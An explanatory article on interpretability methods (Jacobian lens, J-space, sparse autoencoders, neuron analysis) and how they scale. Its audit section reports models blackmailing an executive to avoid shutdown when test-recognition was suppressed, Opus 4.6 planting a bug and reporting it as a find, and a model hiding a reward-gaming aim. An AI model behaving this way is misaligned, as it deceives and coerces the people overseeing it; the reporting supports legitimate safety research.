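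The best evidence about more abstract concepts comes from personality traits. Murphy and Brostow took directions for seven traits from four chat models and mapped them between model families, using rotations fitted only to the models' activations for ordinary words. The mapped directions had 57 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own directions (95 per cent interval 38 to 78), so a mapping fitted to ordinary words can also help locate personality traits. All four models had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, however, so the test shows transfer between different companies' models but doesn't show transfer from small models to large ones.

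Convergence may also be uneven. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports that larger models rated words more like people do on most aspects of meaning, but not on emotion or on whether something is alive. Two models could likewise be similar on most aspects of meaning but differ on a few, and an average over many words would hide the differences. A direction for recognising a test, like the one Lindsey's team found in Claude Sonnet 4.5, might have a close counterpart in the next model or none. The developer can find out by mapping the old direction into the new model and comparing its effect with that of one found from scratch in that model.

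## How can internal states be read as single words?

Researchers can use a lens to find out what a model represents at a given moment, which a match between two models' state spaces doesn't reveal. A lens maps an activation to a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. Every language model already maps vectors to words with the unembedding at the end of its stack, and lenses differ in how they connect an earlier layer to the unembedding.

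### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the unembedding to an earlier activation as if it were the final one. In a model with two coordinates, the unembedding might have the row (1, 0) for "France" and (0, 1) for "the". A final state of (2, 1) would then give "France" a score of 2 and "the" a score of 1. If an earlier layer stores the same information in the same coordinates, the logit lens reads it correctly. Late layers come close to this, because each layer only adds to a running total. But an early layer might store the information with the coordinates swapped, as (1, 2), so the logit lens would rank "the" first.

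The tuned lens corrects for such differences by training. For each layer, researchers fit a matrix and a constant vector that transform the internal state, so that applying the unembedding gives probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the model's answer but poor at showing the steps towards it.

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens is based on how a small change in an activation would affect the final state. A Jacobian is a table of these effects. The entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final state per unit change in coordinate j of the activation. If later layers swap the two coordinates, the Jacobian has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying it by (1, 2) gives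 (2, 1), and the unembedding correctly ranks "France" first.

For layer ℓ of a real model, the lens is

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

E averages over positions t, all positions t′ at or after t, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. W_U is the unembedding, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

Averaging over texts separates a general tendency to produce a word from how one text uses the concept. Suppose a direction represents France. In a sentence about capitals, strengthening it might raise the score of "France" by 1 and that of "Paris" by 2, so a Jacobian from that sentence alone would rank "Paris" first. In sentences about languages, money and continents, it might again raise "France" by 1, but "French", "euro" and "Europe" respectively by 2. Over the four sentences, the average effect is 1 on "France"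 and 0.5 on each of the other words, so "France" ranks first.

It also matters that the lens includes later positions. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the model already retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", even though that word is unlikely to come next but could plausibly come later. Versions of the lens that count only the current position beat the logit lens by a small margin.

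According to the review, a derivative works better than a fitted prediction because it stays closer to what the activation contains now. When a model represents basketball, later layers compute many related things, and a fitted map learns to predict those as well. A derivative describes a change too small to trigger that further processing.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step. The Jacobian lens recovered more of these steps than the other two lenses on all six sets. In one prompt, the model had to identify the planet Mars before it could find the answer, "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 per cent of the way through the model. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next word, as expected, because it shows the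 steps before an answer.

### The J-space

The lens gives one direction for each word at each layer, which is a row of the matrix W_U·J_ℓ. A vocabulary has more words than the residual stream has coordinates, so combinations of these directions can usually produce any activation. The J-space is the much smaller set of activations that a few of these directions can produce when combined with nonnegative weights. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow at most 25 directions.

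The definition needs a limit on how many directions can be combined at once. Take three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one can be used at a time, the allowed points form three rays from the centre. If two can be combined, the allowed points fill the whole plane, so the definition excludes nothing.

An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Gurnee and colleagues used for most experiments, this component accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations. They argue that this small part works like the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, in which the brain makes a limited selection of its information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the models experience anything.

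### Reporting, holding and using a concept

Most of the causal tests swap two concepts. The researchers measure how much of each word's direction an activation contains, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. After they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model named rugby.

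That result follows partly from how the lens is built, since its directions are those that make a model output particular words. A harder test uses words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the model's internal state changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this type, swapping in a randomly chosen alternative produced the answer matching that alternative in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

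Swapping the intermediate concept ("spider") took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer ("8"). This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer, and that the swap doesn't work merely because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8". The review called this evidence persuasive, although in its reproduction on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept on some prompts.

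Gurnee and colleagues also represented concepts by averaging activations, without using the lens, and then split each representation into its J-space component and the rest.

| What the researchers swapped | Named the new concept | Gave the answer for the new concept |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| The rest | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space amounts held fixed | 0% | 6% |

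The first column of results counts a success if the new concept is among the model's five most likely words, and the second requires the new answer to be the most likely. The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the concepts used for naming and about 10 to 15 per cent in those used for reasoning. Most of a representation can therefore have little effect on what a model reports or infers, and a measure that weights directions by variance could miss the part that has more effect.

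Models can also place a concept in the J-space on instruction. Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, and the lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" at successive depths, though neither appeared in the model's text. Larger Claude models tended to do this more reliably. Telling a model to ignore a concept reduced the concept's presence, but it was still more present than when the prompt gave no instruction.

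Different parts of the model can use the same direction. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent in different prompts. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps produced the matching answer at normal strength and 101 did at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space or represent them along directions that the lens doesn't find.

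### What stays outside, and how much fits inside

Some tasks use information without drawing on its J-space component. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in both tasks, so a word's presence in a readout doesn't show that the model is using it.

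In another task, the model matched the line width of the text it was given without any number appearing in the readouts. When it was asked how long a line was, the readouts contained the number, and changing them changed its answer. Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that bypass the J-space "automatic", but they can't predict which tasks will do so.

About 25 lens directions are typically active at once in the middle layers. There are fewer separate ideas than that, because many of the words can belong to one topic. After the model had read a few items from an 80-word list of animals, the readouts included almost every animal on the list, even those it hadn't yet read. When the words were unrelated, the readouts at any point included only about six of the words already read across all the middle layers combined, and one or two in any single layer.

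To see what the model loses without the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model did nearly as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given text. Its summaries, translations and analogies became worse than those of the unaltered Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its descriptions of experience, whether its own or a fictional person's, became flat and mechanical.

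Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. Writing down an intermediate result apparently reduces the need to hold it in the J-space. If that also applies to newer models, a lens could be most useful for studying the unwritten reasoning at which Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra have improved. However, the experiments used older models, and practice might make some of that reasoning automatic, in which case a lens could miss it.

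### Reading silent assessments in audits

Anthropic applied the lens to a test in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Before the model had written anything, the readouts included "leverage", "threat", "fake" and "fictional". Anthropic then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments connected with tests and simulations. The share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

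According to the review, this result is less reliable than the reasoning tests. Removing the directions makes the model less likely to write words such as "test", and that omission could itself change what the model does next. But about 52 of the 180 unaltered responses didn't mention a test, and none of those contained blackmail. If omitting the words were enough to produce the 7 per cent blackmail rate seen after removal, about four of the 52 should have contained it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that recognising a test restrained the model even when it didn't mention one.

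In other audits, the lens showed assessments that were missing from the model's text. After Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, it decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readouts when it made that decision, and "fake" appeared as it made the edit. Opus 4.5 ignored forged search results without comment, while the readouts included "injection" and "fraud".

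Gurnee and colleagues also tested models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cater to a grading system's known biases and to conceal this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even on questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model's. The logit lens showed neither word. Anthropic knew the hidden aim in advance, so the test doesn't show that an auditor without that knowledge would have noticed these traces of it.

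For routine monitoring, a developer could reduce the readout to a score. Anthropic scored how strongly Opus 4.6's activations favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over 100 unrelated words. Rewriting test prompts to seem more realistic lowered the average score in all eleven sets of tests, significantly in eight. But only 10 of 16 sets of evaluations scored higher than ordinary Claude.ai conversations. The score is therefore better for tracking changes in the tests than for classifying a single conversation.

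A commenter on the review tested the lens as a detector on Qwen2.5-7B, using cases in which the model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple word-counting method scored 0.690, a smaller advantage than the commenter had required in advance. The review recommends expecting both missed concepts and false positives, so the lens is better for suggesting what to investigate than for drawing conclusions.

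### Missing concepts and unreadable layers

The lens can show only concepts that have a single token. Claude's vocabulary has no token for "blackmail", so the readouts in the email test contained "black". The readout is also an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a statement about spiders or from a question about whether all animals with eight legs are spiders.

One extension, the template lens, covers about 12,700 common words, including longer ones. For each word, Anthropic had Claude write short passages that lead up to it, recorded the activations just before the word would appear, and computed the direction that best distinguishes them from the activations before other words. The template lens read "photosynthesis" where the Jacobian lens found only "phot". However, it sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its words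 in advance. Methods that describe an activation in phrases or sentences don't need a preset word list, though some require training more models.

In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the readouts were mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the J-space was empty there or the lens was failing. An experiment that didn't use the lens suggested that the model itself changes at that depth. The researchers replaced a country's name in the input with a mixture of two countries' vectors. Activations in early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, while those from about 38 per cent of the way through settled on one country or the other.

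Later work shows that flaws in the lens also made early layers hard to read. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* treats some of the model's nonlinear steps as constants when computing the Jacobian, so that fewer errors build up on the way back through the layers. At the word "Verona", the modified lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the original ranked it below 1,000th. In most models, removing the modified lens's directions from the first half of the layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions more than removing the original lens's directions did. This is only partial evidence that the earliest readouts matter to the answer, because the original lens could already read some of the layers in that half.

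The advantage of the R-lens grew with model size. It was absent in the smallest dense model and the smallest mixture of experts, and largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Depth may be the reason, because larger models usually have more layers over which errors can build up. A researcher who used the original lens at every size could mistake its growing error for a change in the models.

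Anthropic's interpretability team described a further repair, the J++ lens, in a preliminary *Circuits Updates* note (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026). Some positions in the 1,000 texts produce very noisy Jacobians, which corrupt the average. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the noisy clusters. It also includes the R-lens changes. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens.

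The result is still one matrix per layer, and it describes only average effects. A direction that pushes a model towards a word in half of all contexts and away from it in the other half would have an average effect of zero. Responses that vary from text to text cancel in the same way on a larger scale. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found that most of the average response cancelled out over 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B. When the lens mapped states across those layers, their top word matched the model's final output only 2 per cent of the time. The lens could still recover the unstated concept "Italy", because the effect of that direction was consistent enough across texts to survive averaging.

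### What a lens costs in a larger model

The work of fitting a Jacobian lens depends mainly on the model's width. For each text, the researcher runs the model forward once and then backward once for every coordinate of the final state. A single backward pass covers all layers and positions. With the parameters fixed, it takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters active for each token. For P texts of T tokens and a model of width d, the total is roughly

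C = 2·N·P·T·d.

The calculation takes about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations for the largest Llama 3 model with 1,000 texts of 128 tokens. Kimi K3 requires about a ninth as many because it has fewer active parameters and is less than half as wide. If a dense model's parameter count grows 10 times and its width grows 2.15 times, the number of operations grows 21.5 times. Adding experts without changing the width or the number of active parameters does not change the number of operations, but the researcher needs enough memory for all the experts.

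Even for a large dense model, this is little computation compared with training, which takes about 6N operations per token. For a model as wide as the largest Llama 3 and trained on 15 trillion tokens, the fit would take about one twenty-thousandth as much computation as the training. A rougher lens fitted on ten texts would take a hundredth of the computation of the full fit, and on Sonnet 4.5 ten texts were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat both older lenses. Wang and Reid used all 1,000 texts and fitted every layer of Qwen3.6-27B in about three hours on at most three Nvidia B200 chips.

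The matrices for L layers contain L·d² numbers in total. That is about a twelfth of the parameter count in a standard dense model, or 34 billion for the largest Llama 3. For Kimi K3 it is 4.8 billion, less than 0.2 per cent of its parameters.

Running a lens continuously to rank a vocabulary of 128,000 words at every layer of a model with Llama's width would add about 73 per cent to the model's own computation, nearly all of it for the unembedding. Monitoring only 1,000 chosen words, with their directions calculated beforehand, would add about half a per cent. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* reports the same pattern for GPT-2 Medium, where monitoring a small set of words added almost no overhead.

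Trained lenses are harder to scale. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier ones had stopped at models with 20 billion parameters. Each lens needs a matrix of d² numbers, and the training program must also store its working values for every entry. Training also uses a lot of memory to compare the lens's probability for every vocabulary word with the model's, at every token. But *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes lenses for models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the largest lens took about four days to train.

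Pettyjohn and colleagues' system, OmniLens, replaces the full matrix with

I + (α/r)·B·A,

where I leaves the activation unchanged, α is a fixed scale, and A and B are narrow matrices with r rows and r columns respectively. This reduces the count from d² to 2dr. With r = 64 and a width of 4,096, six such lenses together have 19 per cent as many numbers as one full lens. To save memory, OmniLens can also score only some of the vocabulary. When the researchers used just the 256 likeliest words on GPT-2, peak memory fell from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes, at some cost in accuracy, especially in early layers.

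The researchers trained 482 lenses on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, six for each layer plus two others. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they ran eight training steps on 96 chips. This run showed that the program works at that size but didn't produce a usable lens. Since these lenses learn to predict the model's output, they probably also tend to skip intermediate steps.

OmniLens made it possible to compare many parts of a model at once. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers looked for toxic words in the readouts from different components, then tried to reduce the model's toxicity by changing those components. They ranked the components by how toxic their readouts were and by how much changing them reduced toxicity, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.43. The outputs of the feed-forward blocks had the least toxic readouts, but changing them reduced the model's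 toxicity the most. Even with a lens on every component, researchers would need causal tests to decide where to intervene.

### Lenses in models that reuse their layers

Some models pass the state through the same layers repeatedly, and a lens fitted in the usual way can fail on them. Wang and Reid studied Ouro, which runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn, which runs a core of four layers 16 times. They treated each repetition as a separate layer and measured the Jacobian to the final state. The lens showed only punctuation for the first three of Ouro's four repetitions.

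When Wang and Reid instead fitted lenses to the end of each loop, the readouts contained meaningful words from the second loop onwards. Ouro's training requires the state at the end of every loop to be readable as a prediction. The next loop then converts that state back into its own format, and no single matrix can reproduce that conversion. In Huginn, lenses worked across about two repetitions.

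The two models also responded differently when researchers edited a concept. Ouro rebuilds its J-space content in each loop, so researchers have to repeat an edit in all the remaining loops or the original concept returns. In Huginn, they succeeded in 98 per cent of cases when redirecting a concept that the model had computed itself, but in 97 attempts the model never named a concept that they had inserted from outside.

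This would matter for closed models if Forkast is right that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. An auditor who applied the standard lens and found only punctuation might wrongly conclude that the model had no relevant thoughts at that stage. Both looped models in the study are small, with 2.6 and 3.5 billion parameters, so lenses for a larger looped model would need separate testing.

### Does the J-space grow with the model?

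Gurnee and colleagues leave open how the J-space changes with model size. The Claude models they studied give only weak evidence, because Anthropic doesn't disclose the models' sizes and their training may differ. Training alone can change what the J-space contains. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, the readouts from the finished Sonnet 4.5 included "unsafe" and "dangerous" while the model was still processing the message, whereas the readouts from the same model before its chat training included "pain" and "now".

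*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on this small model, both with 30 texts and with 150. The number of texts probably doesn't explain the failure, since ten were enough for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-2 may lack a comparable J-space, or the lens may not suit it. The reproductions on Qwen3.6-27B show that the main effects aren't unique to Claude, but together with the GPT-2 failure they don't establish a trend with model size.

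Elie Bakouch's *J-space, open models* sets out to measure the trend on open models. Its measure of capacity, the participation ratio, counts how many independent directions a layer's word vectors use. If λ₁ to λₙ are the amounts of variation along each direction, the ratio is

(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²).

The participation ratio is 2 for two directions with equal variation, and 1.6 for two with variation of 3 and 1. In the middle layers, the vectors for 4,096 common words used between 200 and 600 effective directions by this measure. The ratio measures the variety of concepts available, which is different from the number active at once, about 25 in Claude. A larger model could have more concepts available without being able to hold more at a time.

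An AI agent running Anthropic's Fable model carried out the experiments almost autonomously and wrote most of the article. Bakouch, who doesn't claim expertise in the field, helped with the questions and some of the design. The agent recalculated every number from the stored results, which helps prevent copying errors but doesn't rule out a badly designed experiment.

One of its own checks shows how such an error can arise. In texts of 128 tokens, the influence of a middle layer in a Qwen model seemed to persist, as its effect after 96 tokens was still 56 per cent as strong as after 12. In texts of 4,096 tokens, the figure was 26 per cent. In the short texts, the agent could measure long distances only from the first few positions, which behave differently. The standard lens is also fitted on texts of 128 tokens, so researchers who want to know how long a concept persists in a large model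 should use longer ones.

Comparing capacity between model sizes has the same weakness as Murphy and Brostow's comparison of common words, because a lens also works from a fixed list of tokens. If a larger model mainly learns more specialised concepts, such as particular proof techniques or types of software fault, fewer of the new concepts will have single-token names. The J-space could then stay the same size by every measure while covering a smaller share of the model's concepts.

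## Can the space be broken into separate concepts or neurons?

A lens works from a list of words, so it can't find a concept that the list leaves out. Researchers have two main ways to break a state into parts without choosing words in advance. They can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that finds directions recurring across many activations, or they can use the model's own neurons. The choice depends on whether models pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which is called superposition. If they do, a second network has to separate the concepts before anyone can interpret them. If they mostly don't, the second network adds computation and error for little benefit.

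### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a state

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation x as a weighted sum of directions from a fixed list, or dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each d is a direction of length 1, each f is the strength of one feature, and b is a constant vector. An encoder calculates the strengths by multiplying the activation by a matrix, adding constants and setting negative results to zero. The dictionary usually has far more directions than the activation has coordinates, so many combinations could rebuild the same activation. Training favours combinations with little total strength, because it minimises

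‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ),

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation and λ sets the penalty on the features' strengths.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4), b is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together rebuild the activation exactly with strengths 3 and 4, and the third does so alone with a strength of 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favors describing the state with one feature. Lowering that feature's strength to 4.95 reduces the loss slightly more. The error rises to 0.0025, but the penalty falls to 0.495, for a total of 0.4975. The penalty therefore makes the autoencoder underestimate a feature's strength even when the dictionary contains exactly the right direction. Some later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of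 the strongest features.

The objective rewards short descriptions and has no term for meaning, so researchers have to check afterwards whether the features in those descriptions correspond to concepts and whether the model uses them.

### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues developed their dictionaries on the one-layer model with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The dictionaries ranged from 512 features to 131,072, or 256 per neuron, and the researchers studied one with 4,096 features in detail. Many of its features had a recognisable subject, while the neurons did not. The researchers also looked for a single number they could use to tell whether an autoencoder was working, but found no satisfactory one.

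In May 2024 Anthropic published three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at each token, and the activations rebuilt from them explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the original activations. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in Anthropic's sample, leaving about 12 million that did.

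OpenAI followed in June with an autoencoder that had 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's activations from 40 billion tokens. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best available autoencoders usually reduced a model's effective training compute by 90 to 99 per cent.

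Bushnaq converts errors into compute because the usual scale makes them look less serious than they are. Raising a model's prediction loss from 1.5 to 2.0 does more damage than raising it from 4.5 to 5.0, because lowering loss from 2.0 to 1.5 takes much more compute than lowering it from 5.0 to 4.5. Neel Nanda agreed in a reply but noted that the conversion is difficult because it requires the right scaling curve for each model. The estimates cover only one autoencoder at one layer. Tracing a calculation through many layers requires many autoencoders, and their errors can add up.

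### How large must a dictionary be?

Anthropic found that larger dictionaries contained features for rarer concepts. The researchers looked for features for items such as chemical elements, cities and animals, and counted how often each item occurred in the training text. A dictionary with n working features was more likely than not to contain a feature for an item that occurred about once in n tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them.

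By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features. The encoder and the dictionary each contain n × d numbers, so for a model as wide as Kimi K3, they would together have about 14 trillion parameters. That is five times as many as Kimi K3 itself has, and they would cover only one of its 93 layers.

Training compute grows faster than the dictionary. OpenAI found that for GPT-4 the number of tokens needed to train an autoencoder with n features grows roughly as n to the power of 0.65. Compute per token grows in proportion to n, so total compute grows as n to the power of 1.65, and a dictionary with ten times as many features takes about 45 times as much compute. OpenAI also found that, with the same number of active features, larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and adding features reduced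 the error more slowly than in smaller models.

These laws predict a dictionary's error but not how many features a model has. There may be no such number, because the features change as the dictionary grows. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one feature, such as "mathematics", with several narrower ones. In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for "animal" may stay inactive at the word "lion" because a separate lion feature covers that case, so an auditor who monitored only the animal feature would miss lions. If a larger model appears to have more features, researchers have to check whether the difference comes from using a larger dictionary.

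### Simple classifiers beat the features

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether autoencoder features help detect harmful intent in users' requests. It trained some classifiers on the features and others directly on the activations. On kinds of request missing from the training data, the classifiers trained on activations were almost perfect, and those trained on features were clearly worse. Training the autoencoders further on chat text closed only about half the gap.

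The autoencoders had probably discarded some of the information that the direct classifiers used. The swaps in the J-space experiments also showed that the unexplained part of an activation can matter more than its share of the variance suggests. The team still found dictionaries useful for noticing unexpected patterns in a dataset, where nobody has labelled examples, but it reduced its work on them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out the team's new approach that December.

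*Methodological disaster zone* notes that the features also do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. Researchers still study them, though. In October 2025 Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described features in a Sonnet 4.5 base model that respond to body parts in a drawing of a dog made with graphics code. Many of them also respond to a face made of keyboard characters. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features, lists dictionaries for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. One, from Alibaba's Qwen-Scope in May 2026, has about 64,000 features for one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model. Anthropic had trained 34 million features two years earlier, so the public tools for open models are still well behind what the scaling rule would require.

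### Did researchers misread the neurons?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the field had turned to dictionaries because researchers made the mistake of accepting too readily that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata had helped collect some of the original evidence for such packing, which came from Inception v1, a 2014 image classifier.

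The best-known example is a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Leiphone's *Overturning Everything* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press, describes a new interpretation in which the neuron responds to V shapes, which also occur in foxes' faces, flames and jets of water, and round shapes such as balls and wheels suppress it. Researchers had relied on a program that generates the image a neuron responds to most strongly. The training data contained many cats and dogs, so the program added whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron's function.

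Another example was a circuit in which information about cars seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Researchers thought the network stored this information in a combination of unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses the combination. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera.

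To test what happens when a network runs short of neurons, Cammarata also cut one layer of Inception v1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons responded to a broader version of a recognisable concept, rather than to the arbitrary mixture that superposition would predict. For example, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. Cammarata found the same pattern in improved versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

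The proposed explanation for the remaining mixtures is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role branches into related ones during training. In a language model, a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated functions.

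For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B. Neurons in most current models can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata treats these two poles separately. About 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the other 2 to 4 per cent. An automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata cautions that the new figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job.

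### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The argument matters less for superposition than it first seems to, because a neuron can be polysemantic for other reasons. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which sharing a neuron between concepts helps a model even though only one concept is ever present at a time. Suppose a text is in one of four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, and each is followed by a different word. The model has one neuron, which can be on or off.

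If the neuron is on only in A, the model predicts the right word there and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, so its average loss is

¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.

If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Training would therefore favour the shared neuron. In this example, A could share the neuron equally well with B, C or D, but real concepts aren't interchangeable. A network that has to merge some of them may do better to merge related ones, as Cammarata's ten-neuron layer did. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists further causes, including features that a model represents nonlinearly.

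Even if every neuron represented one clear concept, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the model. Each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. The largest Llama 3 model has 53,248 neurons in each of 126 layers, or about 6.7 million in total, and they all write to the same 16,384 coordinates. With about 410 neurons per coordinate, their output vectors can't all be orthogonal.

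Neurons therefore divide the state differently from a dictionary. A researcher can record which neurons fired and add up what they wrote, but can't recover that list from the sum alone. The sum also omits the embedding and everything attention added, so explaining every neuron would still leave part of the state unexplained. A dictionary or a lens starts from the whole state, which includes all these contributions.

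Studies of language models suggest that how much features overlap varies by layer. In 2023, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained classifiers to detect more than 100 features, limiting how many neurons each classifier could use. In seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, early layers represented many features in superposition, using combinations of neurons, while middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for higher-level properties of a text. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, though the trend varied by feature.

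### How neurons compare with dictionaries

Part of the earlier case against neurons came from an unfair comparison. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers had often compared dictionary features with the coordinates of a feed-forward block's output. Those coordinates have no special status, unlike the neurons inside the block.

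Arora and colleagues compared neurons, output coordinates and dictionary features in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is". For each kind of component, they looked for the smallest set that preserves the model's preference for the right verb when everything outside the set is fixed at its average value. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of output coordinates. With a better method for ranking components, about 200 neurons almost fully reproduced the model's preference, and the sets of neurons were as small as the sets of dictionary features.

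The same approach worked on questions that require an unstated step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented that state, and changing them changed the model's answer. Since the neurons are part of the model, this analysis has no reconstruction error and doesn't require training a dictionary first.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Cammarata's ideas on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. For each token, the model uses experts with a total of 4,096 neurons at each layer. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations at each layer and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent.

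An early OpenAI scaling study found that loss falls roughly as the 0.05 power of training compute, which lets us put the 2.9 per cent rise in loss on Bushnaq's scale. On that curve, the rise is equivalent to training with a little over half the compute. Other scaling curves would make the damage look greater, but it would still be much smaller than GPT-4's tenfold reduction in equivalent compute, even though Tigges and colleagues removed activations in every layer at once.

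However, removing weak activations is a smaller change than rebuilding a whole state. It shows that most neurons hardly matter at any given token, but not that the remaining ones are easy to understand. To study what neurons do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier components made each neuron fire and which later components used its output. They then grouped each neuron's firings into modes, which are sets of cases where the neuron plays the same part in the calculation. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

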